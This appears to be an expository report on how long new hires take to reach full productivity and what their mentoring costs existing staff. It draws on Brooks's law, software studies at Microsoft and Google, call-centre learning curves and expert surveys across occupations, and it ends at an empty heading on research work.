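# Onboarding ramp-up time and the productivity cost new hires impose on existing staff

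## What ramp-up time and onboarding cost are

Ramp-up time is the number of months a new team member takes to reach full speed. Onboarding is the process of getting there, which involves setting up tools, reading, asking questions, trying things and correcting them. During those months, the team loses output in two ways. The newcomer produces less than an established colleague would in the same job. Established colleagues also produce less than they did before, because they spend part of their week teaching, answering questions and reviewing the newcomer's work.

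A newcomer is a person who has joined the team but is not yet fully productive. An incumbent is a person who was already on the team and fully productive when the newcomer arrived. Full productivity means the output of a typical incumbent in the same role, by whatever measure a study uses. Ramp-up time, written T, runs from the joining date to the month in which the newcomer reaches full productivity. The team loses less than T months of output because newcomers produce something during that time. For example, a newcomer whose productivity rises in a straight line from zero to full over six months does three months' work in that period, so the team loses three months of output.

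The mentoring load, m, is the working time one newcomer takes from incumbents, as a share of one full-time incumbent's time. If two colleagues each spend one day a week on a newcomer, m is 0.4. The value of m in the first days is m0. Net contribution is the newcomer's output minus the incumbent output lost because of them. A newcomer who works at 30 percent of full productivity and takes up 0.4 of an incumbent's time has a net contribution of −0.1, which means the team would have produced more that month without them. This calculation values every hour of incumbent time at the average. If the most knowledgeable people do the training, their hours may well be worth more than the average, and then m understates the loss.

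A negative month is not by itself a reason to avoid hiring. *How to avoid being a victim of Brooks' law* (2014), a blog post on software projects, describes training as an investment in which the project gives up some effort now and gets back the output of trained people later. How long the project takes to recover that effort depends on T and m.

### Brooks's law

The best-known claim about this investment comes from software. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Frederick Brooks (1975) wrote that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", which he called Brooks's Law. He introduced the law with the words "oversimplifying outrageously", which people who quote it tend to leave out. Brooks had managed the development of IBM's System/360 computers and their operating system, OS/360. By his count, more than 1,000 people worked on OS/360 at the peak, and it took perhaps 5,000 man-years.

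Brooks criticized the use of the man-month, the work one person does in one month, as a unit for planning. A job's cost depends on the number of people multiplied by the number of months, but its progress does so only if the workers can divide the job and never need to talk, as in picking cotton. Some jobs can't be divided, so adding a person doesn't speed them up. Most programming can be divided, but the workers then have to spend time communicating.

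Brooks split the burden into training and intercommunication. Each worker has to learn the technology, the goals, the overall strategy and the plan of work, so the training effort grows in proportion to the number of workers. Intercommunication grows faster. If every part of the task needs coordinating with every other part, n people make n(n−1)/2 pairs, so three people make three pairs and five people make ten. Brooks's 1995 summary of the book lists a third part, the work and disruption of dividing the task again.

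How long each cost lasts matters for a hiring decision. The newcomer's slow start and the incumbents' training effort end once the newcomer is up to speed, but the extra communication continues for as long as the team stays that size. This report covers the slow start and the training effort. Researchers still disagree about how large the communication cost is. In *Big Data = Big Insights?*, Gote (2022) tried to explain why studies of very similar data from the code-hosting site GitHub reached opposite conclusions about whether developers in larger teams each produce less. Gote's own analysis found that productivity fell with team size in all cases, according to *Oops!... I did it again* (2025), a replication study.

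Brooks's worked example separates the costs more clearly than his law does. Three people are to finish a 12 man-month task in four months, with a milestone due at the end of each month. They reach the first milestone only after two months. If the planners underestimated only that first quarter of the work, 9 man-months remain with two months left. Finishing on time would take 4.5 people, so the manager adds two.

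In month three, one of the three incumbents trains the two newcomers. Brooks counts this as 3 man-months spent on work outside the original estimate, two for the newcomers' time and one for the trainer's. T is therefore one month, m is 0.5 for each newcomer, and the pair's net contribution that month is −1 man-month. The other two incumbents complete 2 man-months of the task, leaving 7. Five trained people now have one month to do 7 man-months of work, so they miss the deadline.

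But they miss it only narrowly. Seven man-months take five people 1.4 months, so the team finishes 4.4 months after the start. The original three alone would have finished after five months. If ramp-up and training were the only drawbacks of adding people, the two extra people would have helped this late project finish sooner.

The result changes because the team also has to divide a three-way task into five parts, loses some finished work in doing so, and needs a longer system test. Brooks therefore says that "substantially more" than 7 man-months remain, and concludes that the product is just as late as if the manager had added no one. He gives no figure for the extra work, but it can be inferred from his conclusion. Five people working from the end of month three to the end of month five put in 10 man-months, so the new division and the longer test must have taken about 3. The month of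 training took the same amount, counting the newcomers' time.

The gap is wider in his second version, where every part of the task takes twice as long as planned. Now 18 man-months remain, nine people are needed to meet the schedule, and the manager adds six. Brooks leaves the calculation to the reader, but he has no doubt that the result will be a poorer product, delivered later than the original three would have delivered it. With the same mentoring load of 0.5 for each newcomer, all three incumbents spend month three on training and no work gets done on the task. Nine people then complete the 18 man-months in two months and finish at the end of month five, while the three alone would finish at the end of month eight. For the enlarged team to finish later than that, repartitioning, testing and communication would have to take more than 27 man-months, over twice the original estimate for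 the entire task. That may happen on a project like OS/360, but it does not follow from ramp-up time and mentoring load, and at least one prominent critic thinks that even Brooks's month of training is far too long.

Brooks also says that, counting only the time lost to training, the manager would need to add four people instead of two to finish on time. This works only if one incumbent can train four newcomers in the month it took to train two, which halves m. If m stays at 0.5, two of the three incumbents have to train, 8 man-months remain instead of 7, and the team of seven finishes about four days late. Brooks assumes but never tests that newcomers who arrive together can share a trainer's time rather than multiply the demand for it.

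In a note to the chapter, Brooks also passes on an early estimate by V. A. Vyssotsky of Bell Telephone Laboratories that a large project can sustain a staff increase of 30 percent a year, and that faster growth strains the informal structure through which people find each other. The same note cites a warning from F. J. Corbató of MIT that a long project must expect to lose 20 percent of its people a year and train their replacements. At both rates, a project of 100 people would take in 50 newcomers a year, 20 of them replacements. Both figures are experienced men's judgments about the large projects of their day, and the note offers no data for either.

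### What a newcomer has to learn

*A Case Study of Onboarding in Software Teams* (2021) gives a fuller list than Brooks did of what new developers have to learn: the code repositories, the customers and what the business values, the development tools and processes, and who is responsible for what on their own and neighboring teams. Written documentation covers only part of this, so they have to ask about the rest. They find it easier to ask a dedicated person, such as a mentor, than to approach the rest of the team. Existing staff have to explain whatever newcomers can't look up, so a gap in the documentation can both lengthen T and raise m.

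Newcomers to a research team have to learn its research agenda as well as its codebase, including which questions the group is pursuing, which ones it tried and dropped, and why. Newcomers of every kind also have to learn what counts as good work, such as when a result is solid enough to show to others. They can learn some of this from finished examples. Much of the rest comes through review, which takes an incumbent's time because the incumbent has to read an attempt and explain what is wrong with it.

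Brooks later described an extreme case in which good documentation was not enough for a new team to continue an old team's work. In *The Mythical Man-Month After 20 Years*, Brooks (1995) recalled perhaps half a dozen attempts by companies to move a project from one laboratory to another, and he had never seen one succeed. Each time the new team in effect started over, although it also had some well-advanced designs and a few people from the old team. He blamed the loss of the old team's "fusion", or cohesion. The loss of unwritten knowledge would explain the failures about as well, and half a dozen remembered cases can't show which explanation is right.

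Outside software, researchers study the same transition as organizational socialization, the process of learning an organization's tasks, roles, people and norms. They track it by three markers: role clarity (understanding what the job requires), task mastery (having the skills and confidence to do it, which some studies call self-efficacy) and social acceptance (being accepted by colleagues). *Newcomer adjustment during organizational socialization* (2007), a meta-analysis of 70 samples, found general support for a model in which these markers link how an organization receives newcomers to how they later perform and whether they stay. *New Horizons for Newcomer Organizational Socialization* (Bauer, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis of 183 studies, added a fourth marker, the newcomer's sense of fitting in with the job and the organization. Task mastery correlated with job performance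 at 0.38, social acceptance at 0.35 and role clarity at 0.23. Perceived fit had no significant correlation with performance.

Social acceptance correlates with performance almost as strongly as the ability to do the job does, which is surprising but fits the idea that newcomers learn much of the work by asking people. Still, a correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14 percent of the variation in performance, and it doesn't show how many months ramp-up takes. Only 12 percent of the studies covered engineering and IT staff. The outcomes in the model (satisfaction, commitment, staying, performance and well-being) all concern the newcomer, and none measures the time that colleagues gave up. This literature helps explain why ramp-up takes as long as it does, but estimates of T and m have to come from other sources.

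### Three meanings of "output falls"

Brooks's law is ambiguous in a way that also affects any claim about hiring and output. In *Brooks' Law Repealed?*, McConnell (1999) asked "later than what?" He described a typical twelve-month project whose manager adds two people in month 11, moves the release to month 14 and ships in month 16. The project is later than planned, but nobody can know whether it would have shipped sooner without the two extra people.

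"Output falls when a team hires" can mean that total output drops below its earlier level, that it drops below what the team would have produced without hiring, or that output per head drops. Suppose a sixth person joins a team of five who each produce one unit a month. In the first month, the newcomer produces 0.1 units and has a mentoring load of 0.3. By the fourth month, the newcomer produces 0.6 units and the load is down to 0.1.

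| Situation | Output before the hire | Output without the hire | Actual output | Actual output per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 0.80 |
| Fourth month | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 0.92 |
| First month, while a new tool makes everyone a tenth faster | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.28 | 0.88 |
| Fourth month, after one incumbent has left | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 0.90 |

In an ordinary first month, output falls by every measure. By the fourth month, only output per head is lower. If a new tool arrives with the newcomer, that month's output is 0.22 units lower than it would have been without the hire, but a manager who watches the total sees no loss because total output has still risen. If an existing employee has left in the meantime, the newcomer makes output half a unit higher than it would otherwise have been, but the hire may look like a mistake because total output is half a unit lower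 than before.

Output per head is below 1 in every row. A team that keeps hiring always has somebody who is still learning, so its output per head can stay low for years even if every hire is a net gain. Net contribution compares the team's output with what it would have produced without hiring, and a hiring decision should depend on that comparison. A team can't get this figure from its own records, because they only show what actually happened.

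## How long software developers take to reach full productivity

Ramp-up is easier to measure in software than in most jobs because developers leave a dated record of much of their work. Software teams keep their code in a version control system, which logs who changed which files and when. A researcher can count a newcomer's changes each month and see when the count matches that of established colleagues. But the count doesn't measure how difficult or important the changes were, and including these factors makes a large difference to the estimated ramp-up time. The number of tasks developers finish levels off within a few months on small and medium projects and within about a year on large ones, but the difficulty and importance of those tasks are still increasing after three years.

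### Code activity at Microsoft

*Ramp-up Journey of New Hires* (Rastogi, Thummalapenta and colleagues, 2015) studied eight Microsoft product groups, including Windows, Office and Azure, over release periods of about two to four years. It measured how long new hires in each group took to reach the median output of existing employees. It used the number of check-ins (changes submitted to the shared code) as a sign of familiarity with the process, lines changed as a sign of effort, and files changed as a sign of how much of the system a developer understood.

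New hires at Microsoft caught up with their colleagues on check-ins first, then on lines changed, and last on files changed. Rastogi and colleagues withheld the units of time for confidentiality and reported only percentages of the longest ramp-up time. Depending on the product group, the median new hire took 32 to 45 percent of that maximum to catch up on check-ins, 45 to 81 percent on lines and 68 to 100 percent on files. If the maximum were 12 months, for example, the median new hire would have caught up on check-ins after four or five months and on files after eight to 12.

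In a follow-up with the same main title, Rastogi, Thummalapenta and colleagues (2017) wrote that new hires "often take several weeks" to reach the productivity of existing employees. The equivalent passage in the 2015 paper has "weeks or months". Neither phrase refers to a particular measure, so they are little help in filling in the missing units, although the 2017 wording would suggest a fairly short maximum.

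Some of the definitions in the 2015 study probably make ramp-up look shorter than it is. The new hires included former interns and employees returning after at least a year away, who already knew something about the company. The existing employees included people who had transferred from elsewhere in Microsoft, and recent transfers would have lowered the median because they were still learning a new codebase. The study also describes new hires as reaching the median, without requiring that they stay there. A developer whose check-ins vary a lot from month to month could therefore be counted as fully productive too early because of one good month.

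The time to a first check-in is a poor shortcut for measuring ramp-up, because new hires who started early didn't get through the rest of their ramp-up any faster. Rastogi and colleagues correlated the time to first check-in with the time from then until the new hire caught up, using all three measures in all eight groups. They report correlations from +0.10 to −0.39 in their text, but their full results range from +0.13 to −0.52. Most new hires made a first check-in quickly. The median time in each group was about 4 to 10 percent of the longest time anyone took, although a quarter of the new hires in the slowest group needed more than 43 percent.

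Only three of the 24 correlations are positive. If anything, late starters needed slightly less time afterwards, perhaps because they had done some of their learning before submitting any code. A manager who gets newcomers to submit a small fix in their first week makes the first submission earlier but may not shorten T. The same caution applies to the time to a newcomer's tenth pull request (a proposed change to shared code), which researchers have used to assess AI tools.

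Prior experience didn't help on these measures. Middle-level hires (one to three years' experience, or a higher degree) and senior hires (more than three years) both took about 20 percent longer than entry-level hires to make a first check-in and about 22 percent longer to catch up on files changed. On lines changed, middle-level hires took 13 percent longer and senior hires 6 percent longer. On check-in counts, the levels differed by only about 5 percent.

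Companies hire senior developers to design, review and plan as well as to write code, but the study compared everyone, whatever their level, with the median employee in the product group. If a senior hire spent two weeks persuading the team to drop a bad design, that work would not count towards their measured productivity. The results therefore don't show that experience slows people down.

### What code activity leaves out

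Rastogi and colleagues also sent a survey to 1,189 developers who had been at Microsoft for 6 to 13 months, and 411 completed it. They asked what had sped up or slowed down ramp-up, so the replies don't show how many months it took. New hires described work that a check-in count misses, such as attending training, reading documentation, reviewing code, building prototypes and sorting through bug reports. Some said that joining just after a release lengthened their ramp-up because there was not much code to write. In that case a low count reflects a shortage of work, and the newcomer may be able to do more.

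The opposite error, overestimating a newcomer's productivity, probably matters more. Managers often start newcomers on small, self-contained tasks, and ten small fixes can produce more check-ins than one difficult change to the core of the system. A newcomer can therefore match the median number of check-ins with work that an established developer would find trivial. AI coding tools make this worse, because a newcomer can use them to submit a lot of working code without understanding the system around it.

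*Developer Productivity for Humans, Part 5* (He, Shen and Zhang, 2023) describes Google's research on onboarding and ramp-up, which compared new engineers' code activity with their own views of their progress. According to *Developer Onboarding and Ramp-Up Time*, DX's newsletter summary of that column, the researchers built candidate measures from the logs of Google's development tools, then surveyed more than 3,000 new engineers about how ramped up they felt on 17 key engineering tasks. The two measures that agreed with the survey answers were normalized coding time per line and the normalized number of lines submitted. As engineers spent longer at Google, they coded faster, submitted more lines and rated themselves as more ramped up.

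This is better than assuming that lines of code measure productivity, but the agreement is weaker support than it looks, because almost any two measures that grow with time in the job will agree. New engineers may also judge their progress partly by how much code they submit. The researchers warned that the measures were "highly erratic and noisy" for individuals and suitable only for comparing training programs across groups.

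They used the measures to study the move to remote onboarding at the start of the pandemic, and found that it slowed ramp-up by three to six weeks. DX doesn't report how long the whole ramp-up took, so it isn't clear how large the delay was in proportion. The pandemic also disrupted much else in these engineers' lives, so some of the delay may have had nothing to do with working remotely.

### Harder and more important work

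Zhou and Mockus (2010) found in *Developer Fluency* that developers' productivity, measured in tasks per month, rose with time on a project and then levelled off. This took a few months in small and medium projects and up to 12 months in large ones. In GitHub data, newcomers' activity levels off after about six months, which is in the same range.

When Zhou and Mockus adjusted for task difficulty, productivity no longer levelled off but kept rising for the entire three years they measured. They also rated how central each task was to the project, meaning how much it affected customers, the system as a whole, the team and future work. Centrality rose in roughly a straight line over the same three years. After a year on a large project, then, a developer finishes about as many tasks per month as they will later, but the tasks keep getting harder and more important.

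Some of that rise may not come from learning. Managers may give central tasks to the people they have known longest, so a newcomer could be ready for such work well before getting any. If weaker developers also tend to leave first, average productivity will rise with tenure among those who remain, even if nobody improves. Both effects would make the time to full productivity look longer than it is, though they seem unlikely to account for three years of steady growth.

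If the growth is real, it complicates the definition of full productivity, because the typical incumbent is still improving too. Suppose that output, adjusted for difficulty, rises in a straight line from the day a person joins, and that all newcomers learn at the same rate. A newcomer would need one year to reach the incumbent's present level if the typical incumbent has been on the team for one year, and three years if the typical incumbent has been there for three. T therefore depends partly on how long existing members have been on the team, and it will be shorter where they joined more recently, even if the team teaches newcomers no better.

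Models for estimating the cost of software projects also include a learning curve that lasts for years. COCOMO II, one of the best known, estimates effort from the size of the planned software, then multiplies it by factors for the team, the product and the working conditions. *Software Cost Estimation with COCOMO II* (Boehm et al., 2000) sets these multipliers by combining expert judgment with data from 161 projects. Three of them reflect the team's experience with the type of application, the platform it runs on, and the programming language and tools. Each equals 1 for a team that averages one year of experience. The last column below combines the three multipliers and converts them into output per person, relative to a team with three years of experience.

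| Team's average experience | Effort multiplier, application only | Effort multiplier, all three kinds of experience | Output per person, relative to a three-year team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 months | 1.22 | 1.74 | 42% |
| 6 months | 1.10 | 1.31 | 56% |
| 1 year | 1.00 | 1.00 | 73% |
| 3 years | 0.88 | 0.73 | 100% |
| 6 years | 0.81 | 0.58 | 126% |

By these figures, a team new to the type of application, the platform, the language and the tools produces a bit over two-fifths as much per person as a team with three years' experience, and after a year it still produces about a quarter less. A team new only to the type of application starts at 72 percent of the experienced team's output per person.

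The multipliers describe the average experience of whole teams, so they may not describe how one newcomer progresses. They also include experience from earlier jobs. A developer who built payment systems elsewhere for three years starts at a new payments company with three years of application experience, without having seen the company's code. The multipliers therefore cover skills a hire can bring from earlier jobs and leave out most of what Microsoft's newcomers were trying to learn. I would not take T from them directly, but they make it less likely that the three-year rise in Zhou and Mockus was just an accident of who got which tasks.

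### Support periods and people's own estimates

Interviews can also be used to estimate ramp-up time, though less exactly. In *The Ramp-Up Problem in Software Projects*, an early study of ramp-up as a subject of its own, Sim and Holt (1998) interviewed four newcomers, whom they called "software immigrants", and found seven patterns in how they settled in. Four interviews can show what newcomers struggle with, but they are far too few to estimate how long ramp-up usually takes.

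*Onboarding Software Developers and Teams in Three Globally Distributed Legacy Projects* (Britto, Cruzes and colleagues, 2017) describes how Ericsson, the Swedish telecommunications company, supports newcomers to a very large and old product when it sets up a team at a remote site with no senior developers. The new developers first spend four to six months in Sweden, where they receive training and do supervised work. A senior developer then goes back with them and mentors them on site for another four to six months. After those eight to 12 months, the team still gets remote support.

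The product was almost 20 years old, and many of the people who wrote its code had left. At another company in the study, a supplier of public transport systems, new developers had one month to familiarize themselves, and some started on simple tasks after two weeks. Britto and colleagues concluded that mentoring lasts longer for products with more legacy code.

The length of a support period can differ from the time newcomers take to become fully productive. Ericsson found it hard to send enough senior developers abroad for long, so on-site mentoring may end before the newcomers are fully productive. A newcomer may also match an incumbent on some parts of the product long before the mentor goes home. The account rests on interviews with three employees and a workshop with five developers, and the study did not measure output. The planned support period, most of a year, is still useful to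 know because Ericsson had experience from over 30 teams on one product.

In *A Case Study of Onboarding in Software Teams*, ten of the 15 Microsoft managers interviewed treated independence as the final checkpoint, a more demanding standard than a normal number of check-ins. An independent developer could answer customers' questions, lead work on complex features and contribute new ideas. The paper cites earlier research in which onboarding could take over six months, even for developers who moved from another team in the same company. Those developers already knew the employer and many of its practices, so they must have spent most of that time learning the new team's code, product and people.

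The most widely circulated industry figures come from vendors. Swimm, which makes documentation software for developers, estimates three to nine months. Pluralsight, which sells technical courses, reports an average of six months, with the answers in two clusters. Both figures are plausible, but they are weak evidence. In an article on HackerNoon, Swimm sensibly advises managers to list what a fully ramped-up developer can do independently, but then tells them to "use your gut" to estimate how long each item takes. Managers who do this are recalling past hires, probably the memorable ones, and each can set a different standard for full productivity.

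A longer ramp-up also makes a tool that promises to shorten it look more valuable, so the sellers have little reason to correct an overestimate. The average is also misleading if the answers form two clusters. If half of the respondents say three months and half say nine, the average is six months, which none of them reported. One group might be working on easier products than the other, or the two groups might mean different things by "productive".

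### How the estimates compare

The time developers take to reach full productivity depends on how productivity is measured, and the best evidence for this comes from comparisons within a single study. At Microsoft, the same new hires took longer to catch up on files changed than on check-ins. In Zhou and Mockus, developers levelled off in tasks per month but not in the difficulty or centrality of their tasks. Comparisons between studies are less reliable because the longer estimates also tend to come from larger and older products.

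A team that wants help with a backlog of routine tasks can reasonably assume a ramp-up time of a few months, or up to a year if the codebase is very large. A team that needs someone to take over an existing developer's hardest work should plan on more than a year, though no study here supports a precise figure.

| Study | What counted as productivity | Setting | Ramp-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rastogi and colleagues | Number of check-ins | Eight Microsoft product groups | 32–45% of the longest time; months not published |
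| Rastogi and colleagues | Lines changed | Same | 45–81% of the longest time |
| Rastogi and colleagues | Files changed | Same | 68–100% of the longest time |
| Zhou and Mockus | Tasks per month | Small and medium projects | A few months |
| Zhou and Mockus | Tasks per month | Large projects | Up to 12 months |
| Swimm; Pluralsight | Managers' and developers' own judgment | Vendor surveys | 3–9 months; 6 months on average |
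| Britto and colleagues | None; length of close support | New remote teams on an old Ericsson product | 8–12 months |
| Boehm and colleagues | Effort to build software of a given size | Team averages in a cost model | Still improving between three and six years |
| Zhou and Mockus | Tasks adjusted for difficulty | Software projects | No levelling-off within three years |
| Zhou and Mockus | Centrality of tasks | Same | Steady rise throughout three years |

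## How long newcomers take in other skilled jobs and in research

Few occupations leave a record as detailed as a version control log, so most published ramp-up times for other jobs are estimates by managers, professional bodies or the newcomers themselves. Call centres are an exception, because the telephone system times every call. For professional jobs, the estimates range from about five months to more than two years.

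### Call-centre agents

De Grip, Sauermann and Sieben (2016), in *The Role of Peers in Estimating Tenure-Performance Profiles*, followed 284 new agents at a Dutch telecommunications company. They measured performance by average handling time, the time an agent takes to talk to a customer and log the call. All agents in the department did the same work, regardless of tenure.

New agents trained for about three weeks before their first working week. Their performance was 48 percent higher after six months than in the first month, and 64 percent higher after a year. If the one-year level counts as full productivity, they started at 61 percent of it and reached 90 percent by six months. Performance followed the logarithm of time in the job, so going from one week to two added about as much as going from 26 weeks to 52.

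De Grip and colleagues then worked out how many hours of learning the company was paying for. Let h(d) be a newcomer's average handling time in week d, H the handling time of an agent with a year's experience, and c the number of calls an experienced agent handles in a week. The hours of on-the-job learning are the sum of (h(d) − H) × c over the weeks until the newcomer catches up. (The paper prints the subtraction the other way round, which would make the total negative.)

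Suppose an experienced agent handles 100 calls a week at five minutes each, and a newcomer in the first month takes 8.2 minutes per call. The newcomer would need another 320 minutes for the same calls, so that week adds 5.3 hours to the total. With the real handling times, the total came to 127 hours per hire. The paper's introduction gives 124, but that is also the paper's figure for formal training, so 127 is probably correct.

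New agents worked 1,090 hours on average in their first year, so 127 hours is about 12 percent of the year, or 1.4 months. A newcomer who started from zero and improved in a straight line over the same 12 months would lose six months of output. An estimate of the loss based on T alone, without the shape of the curve, can therefore be very wrong. Formal training took another 124 hours, bringing the total to between a fifth and a quarter of the first year's hours.

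Even 127 hours probably overstates the lost output. In the example, the newcomer handles 61 calls in the 500 minutes an experienced agent needs for 100. An experienced agent could handle the missing 39 calls in 195 minutes, but the formula counts 320. The formula also leaves out any time colleagues spent helping. Some of the gain in speed may have reduced quality, because more customers seemed to call back within a week as agents went through their first three months. De Grip and colleagues concluded that the gain in speed outweighed any loss of quality.

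Two-thirds of the new agents left the department within a year, which could also have distorted the curve. But among agents who stayed at least three months, those who later left had improved about as fast as those who didn't. The part-time hours matter more for comparisons with other jobs. The 1,090 hours equal only about 27 weeks of full-time work, so a full-time agent might reach the same level in six or seven months.

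The agents may well also have learned faster in more experienced teams, but how much faster is uncertain. Newcomers in teams with longer-serving members needed 102 hours by the same calculation, compared with 160 in less experienced teams. Management assigned new agents to whichever teams had vacancies, which makes the comparison fairly credible. However, the two groups' learning curves differed significantly only in the first three months, and average team tenure had no significant effect when De Grip and colleagues tested it directly.

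The loss is small because the job is routine. A call lasts minutes, so an agent gets a lot of practice in a week and often learns straight away whether an answer worked. Agents also do the same task at the end of the year as in the first week, whereas the software developers in the Zhou and Mockus study were still moving on to harder tasks after three years.

De Grip and colleagues also cite earlier measurements from two other jobs. Windshield installers improved by 82 percent in their first year, so they started at 55 percent of their one-year level. Navy recruiters improved by roughly 350 percent, mainly because they achieved so little in the first month, so they started at about 22 percent. Recruiting someone probably takes longer than fitting a windshield, so part of that slow start may be a delay before the work shows results, and that delay would be much longer in research.

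### Managers' and experts' estimates

*Getting New Hires Up to Speed Quickly* (Rollag, Parise and Cross, 2005), published in MIT Sloan Management Review, reported that new hires take an average of eight weeks to reach full productivity in clerical jobs, 20 weeks in professional jobs and more than 26 weeks as executives, and that the learning curve costs companies between 1 and 2.5 percent of revenue. These figures appear to be measurements, and the article credits them to a 2003 study by Mellon Financial Corporation.

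Mellon's figures came from an opinion survey. TD Magazine's *SurveySays Learning Curves* (2003) reports that it asked people to estimate the time to full productivity in eight job categories, and that two-thirds of the respondents worked in human resources. PLANSPONSOR's *External Hires Take Longer To Catch-On* reports 67 respondents and gives the results as medians. The 20 weeks for professionals is therefore the median estimate of at most 67 people, most of whom did not manage the hires in question. The revenue figure depends on the same guesses, because Mellon converted the estimated curves into unproductive days and then into money.

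The survey's comparison of external and internal hires may be more useful, since the same people estimated both. The medians were 20 weeks for external professionals and 12 for internal ones, 25 and 14 for managers, and 26 and 16 for executives. By these medians, internal hires take 56 to 62 percent as long as external hires, although Rollag, Parise and Cross say in a note that internal transfers get up to speed about twice as fast. Their claim is closer to Mellon's count of unproductive days, which was around 50 percent lower for internal hires. Internal hires can lose half as many days without getting up to speed twice as fast because they start closer to full productivity.

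The eight-week gap for professionals is a rough estimate of how long it takes to learn the employer rather than the job. It may overstate that time, because companies often promote people who already know part of the new job.

In *How long are newcomers new in different occupations?* (2021), Capitano, Mishra and colleagues report much longer estimates. They asked 161 board members of professional associations how long new members of their occupation typically take to master the required tasks and perform them efficiently. The answers covered 35 occupations, including these eight.

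| Occupation | Experts asked | Mean months to task mastery | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil engineer | 5 | 52.7 | 37.9 |
| Management consultant | 7 | 32.3 | 15.7 |
| Computer or IT analyst | 4 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| Lawyer | 3 | 29.0 | 8.7 |
| Psychologist | 4 | 26.5 | 14.7 |
| Environmental geologist | 3 | 25.7 | 11.6 |
| Mechanical engineer | 3 | 6.1 | 5.3 |
| Customer service representative | 3 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

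The individual figures are not reliable. The figure for civil engineers is almost nine times that for mechanical engineers, which is surely wrong, and the figure for nursing assistants is 37.5 months, compared with 13.2 for registered nurses. Differences between occupations accounted for only 19 percent of the variation in the answers, so experts in the same occupation often disagreed widely.

The overall pattern is easier to believe. Newcomers took longer to master occupations that need a wider range of knowledge, skills and abilities. They took longer to understand what the job required when the work had less structure and allowed more freedom in decisions. Task mastery took over 14 months longer than either role clarity or social acceptance, so a newcomer who knows what to do and is accepted by colleagues may still be far from full productivity.

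Part of the gap between Mellon's 20 weeks and the two years or more for most of these professions is probably due to differences in which newcomers the figures cover. A company's external hires include people who have done the same job elsewhere. Capitano and colleagues asked experts about "new professionals", which many would take to mean people still learning the profession. Several of the experts commented that newcomers with experience in the field settle in faster.

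Estimates for executives vary less. CBS News' *Changing Jobs is a Challenge, Even for Executives* describes a survey of 150 participants in which 36 percent said external hires take six to nine months to get up to speed and 26 percent said they take longer. Mellon's median of 26 weeks is at the bottom of the six-to-nine-month range.

### Newcomers' own estimates

Researchers have also measured how long a job takes to learn by asking people who have just learned it. Pinder and Schroeder (1987) put four questions to employees who had transferred within one country to measure their "time to proficiency", the time a transferred employee needs to become proficient in the new job. Waxin, Brewster and Ashill (2019), in *Expatriate time to proficiency*, adapted those questions for 224 managers and technical specialists on assignment in New Delhi. Two questions concerned the official demands of the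 job and two the informal ones, and the researchers averaged the four answers to get each person's time to proficiency.

The respondents had been in their posts for 20 months on average, so many were recalling events from long before. Both research teams tested for one possible bias by checking whether the estimates varied with time in the post, and found no significant correlation. In an earlier sample in Norway, expatriates' own estimates did not differ significantly from their supervisors' estimates. That is somewhat reassuring, although the supervisors may have heard the same account from the employees.

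A bigger difficulty is that Waxin and colleagues define "proficient" as full performance in one place and as an acceptable level of performance in another. Call agents were at 90 percent of their one-year level after six months and needed another six months to reach the remaining 10 percent. A respondent who took "proficient" to mean "acceptable" could therefore report half the time of one who took it to mean "full", even if both had learned at the same speed.

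Morrison and Brantner (1991), in *What Affects How Quickly a New Job is Learned?*, asked 292 department heads on US Navy ships how well they currently knew ten parts of their job, rather than when they had learned it. The scale ran from knowing nothing to doing the task automatically. The officers had been in the job for 1 to 32 months. Time in the job explained 28 percent of the variation in their ratings, so officers who had served equally long still rated themselves quite differently.

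Most of these postings lasted 18 to 23 months. Morrison and Brantner cite Gabarro's work on managers, which suggests that it takes three years or more to learn to do such a job automatically, so many officers would have moved on before they finished learning. The officers' ratings also dropped between the eighth and tenth months, when they were negotiating their next assignment. A researcher on a two-year contract may face both problems.

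Chen (2005), in *Newcomer adaptation in teams*, followed 65 project teams and found that newcomers' performance improved most early in socialization. How well newcomers performed at the start and how much they improved each helped predict how well the team did later. *Jumpstarting the Socialization Experience* tracked the adjustment of 985 new hires at a large technology company from their first day to the end of their first year, and the average on every measure was highest at the last survey. Together, the two studies fit a curve like the call agents', with quick gains first and slower ones for months afterwards.

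The length of a study also limits the ramp-up time it can detect. Chen and Klimoski (2003), in *The impact of expectations on newcomer performance in teams*, studied 70 newcomers to high-tech project teams for two months. That is long enough to see who starts well, but too short to see whether anyone levels off after a year. Capitano and colleagues complain that most researchers who study newcomers give little or no reason for the period they cover.

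### What experienced hires leave behind

An experienced person's performance depends partly on the colleagues, equipment and routines of the old workplace. People who have done similar work elsewhere may therefore need time to adjust to a new job, even though employers often look for them in the expectation that they will be productive immediately.

Heart surgeons are an unusually good test case because some operate at several hospitals during the same period. In *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, Huckman and Pisano (2006) compared the same surgeons' patient death rates across hospitals, adjusted for how ill the patients were. Surgeons' results at a hospital improved with the number of operations they had recently done there, but not significantly with the number done elsewhere. A surgeon's general skill was the same at each hospital, so the benefit must have come from something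 local, such as familiarity with the staff and equipment.

Security analysts, who study companies and advise investors on their shares, are closer to researchers. In *Can They Take It With Them?*, Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008) studied analysts whom investors had voted among the best. Overall, the performance of those who changed employers fell immediately and stayed lower for at least five years. Analysts who moved between firms of similar quality did worse for two years. Those who moved to a stronger firm, or brought colleagues with them, had no significant decline.

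These rankings reflect clients' opinions as well as the quality of the work, so an analyst could fall in them because the new firm promotes its research less effectively. Weaker promotion can't easily explain why bringing colleagues along helped, though analysts who manage to bring a team may differ in other ways. The two-year figure is the most relevant one for a hiring manager because it suggests that an expert who moves to a comparable organization can take about two years to get back to their old level, even though they already know the profession.

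Other studies disagree about how much prior experience helps. In the Navy study, officers who had just held the same position on another ship rated themselves higher from the start, while experience of similar tasks in a more junior post had no direct effect. *When new talent scores* (Schuth, Brosi and colleagues) found that professional footballers in Europe's top five leagues performed better at their new clubs if they brought more skill and experience (human capital) with them. But *Adjusting to new work teams* (Beus, 2013) found that the length and amount of basketball players' experience did not by themselves predict how well they adjusted to a new team.

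The comparison also depends on the job. A footballer plays under the same rules at every club, and a naval department head does much the same job on every ship. Rastogi and colleagues found that experienced developers at Microsoft, where each product has its own code, caught up no faster than entry-level ones. Years of relevant experience may still make someone a better hire, but they are a poor reason to assume that person will need no ramp-up time.

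### Research work

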